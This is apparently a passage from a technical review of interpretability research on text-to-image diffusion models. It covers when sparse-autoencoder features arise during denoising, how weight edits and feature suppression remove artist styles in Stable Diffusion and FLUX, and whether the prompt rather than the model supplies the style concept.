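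Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, developed a way to find when individual features arise during denoising. Most of a layer's activation at one step is predictable from the step before, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on the unpredictable remainder to capture changes as they enter. They divided Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising into five intervals. For 59% of their features, at least three-fifths of the squared change fell within one interval, compared with 37% of features from an autoencoder trained on the raw activations.

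They also switched the prompt partway through generation and used the few features that changed most to work out when the switch happened. The method could be used to find when "in the style of Monet" starts to affect a picture. So far, it has shown that many features are tied to a definite time in generation, but not that style features are tied to a late one.

### Removing a style

If a site really controls a style, disabling it should stop the model from producing that style and leave the rest of its abilities alone. Basu and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the one place they had found in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They changed a single weight matrix there so that an artist's name produced nearly the same output as the word "painting". If k is the vector for the name, v the desired output and W′ the original matrix, the new matrix W minimises

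‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. If k has length 1, the solution gives

Wk = (v + λW′k) / (1 + λ)

so the name's new output is a weighted average of "painting" and its old output. For any vector u perpendicular to k, Wu = W′u, so the edit has no effect on it. This helps to explain how the researchers could remove Van Gogh's style without harming Monet's, although the vectors for two painters' names are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular.

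The edit removed the styles only when it was made in the layer that tracing had identified, not in any of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers. The researchers removed up to ten styles and objects at once, and in a larger test they removed the styles of 50 artists. The edit breaks the link between an artist's name and the style but leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so the model can presumably still paint swirling strokes if other words prompt it to.

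In 2024, Basu and colleagues edited the denoiser's style layers in the same way. The images' match with the removed style, as measured by CLIP, fell most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. The edits did not work well in DeepFloyd, whose text encoder spreads information about an artist over more words of the prompt.

Other researchers have removed styles by suppressing sparse features. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the makers of a benchmark had trained further on 50 styles and 20 objects. They trained one autoencoder on a late block, up.1.2, to remove styles, and another on the block before it to remove objects. To find the features for a style such as "Cartoon", they gave each feature i a score at each denoising step:

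score = μᵢ(style) / Σ μⱼ(style) − μᵢ(other) / Σ μⱼ(other)

Here μᵢ is the feature's average activation, and each sum runs over all the features. A feature that supplies 2% of the total activation in cartoons and 0.1% in other pictures scores 0.019. Most features scored close to zero, so only a few were specific to any one style.

The method multiplies the chosen features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active, which reverses them instead of switching them off. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2. Switching it off lowers the activation by 2, but reversing it to −2 lowers it by 4 and pushes the picture away from the style. Successfully removing a style this way therefore shows that the features affect it, but not that the model needs them to produce it.

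Cywiński and Deja report that their method removes styles better than earlier methods on the benchmark, with little effect on the model's other abilities. They also argue that methods which retrain the model often only mask a style, so a carefully designed prompt can bring it back. They found their own method more resistant to such attacks. However, it does not change the model's weights, so the style returns in full if the autoencoder is removed.

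Suppression was much less effective in FLUX. When Shabalin and colleagues subtracted features, they could remove only small details, and even that required more complex prompts than adding features did. The removal studies show that researchers can block the usual way a model produces a style, often with little effect on other content, but none shows that the model can't produce the style in some other way.

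### Whether the prompt supplies the concept

All these models learned from captioned pictures, and most of the experiments named the style in the prompt. The sites they found may therefore be where a model processes an instruction rather than where it represents a concept it formed on its own. The units that Basu and colleagues switched off support this objection, because they respond only to words. Olson and colleagues likewise steered Stable Diffusion through sparse features of its text encoder, which processes the prompt before image generation begins. Training sparse autoencoders without labels does not by itself remove the problem. Nearly all the prompts that Cywiński and Deja used for training ended with a phrase such as "in Cartoon style", so the name of each style was already present in the activations.

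Some results are harder to explain by the prompt's instructions alone. B-LoRA learns a style from a reference picture using the prompt "A [v]", where "[v]" is a placeholder that names no style. The style still ends up mainly in the correction to the fifth block, so that block can control a style that the prompt doesn't describe. However, training the correction changes the block's weights, so the result does not show that the block already represented that style.

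Xu and colleagues steered the generator without changing its weights. In some tests, the prompt did not mention the new colour or material, and in others it asked for a different one. Steering still moved many pictures towards the new look, so the denoiser has directions for appearance that work without a matching prompt. But these directions controlled local properties, such as the red colour of a dress. The anime feature in FLUX is closer to an artistic style, but it worked only when the prompt already asked for a cartoon.

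To rule out the influence of language, researchers need a generator that has never learned from captions. Bau and colleagues' church generator learned without captions and still formed concepts of content, such as trees. Cywiński and Deja describe a study in which other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a diffusion model that generates pictures without a prompt. Those researchers found visual features and related them to the pictures' classes, but a class such as "dog" describes content rather than style.

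Neither result shows that a generator forms a concept of style on its own. To test this, researchers could train a generator on uncaptioned paintings that show the same subjects in many styles. They could then look for a direction that turns an Impressionist harbour into a Baroque one without moving the boats, and that also turns an Impressionist portrait into a Baroque one.
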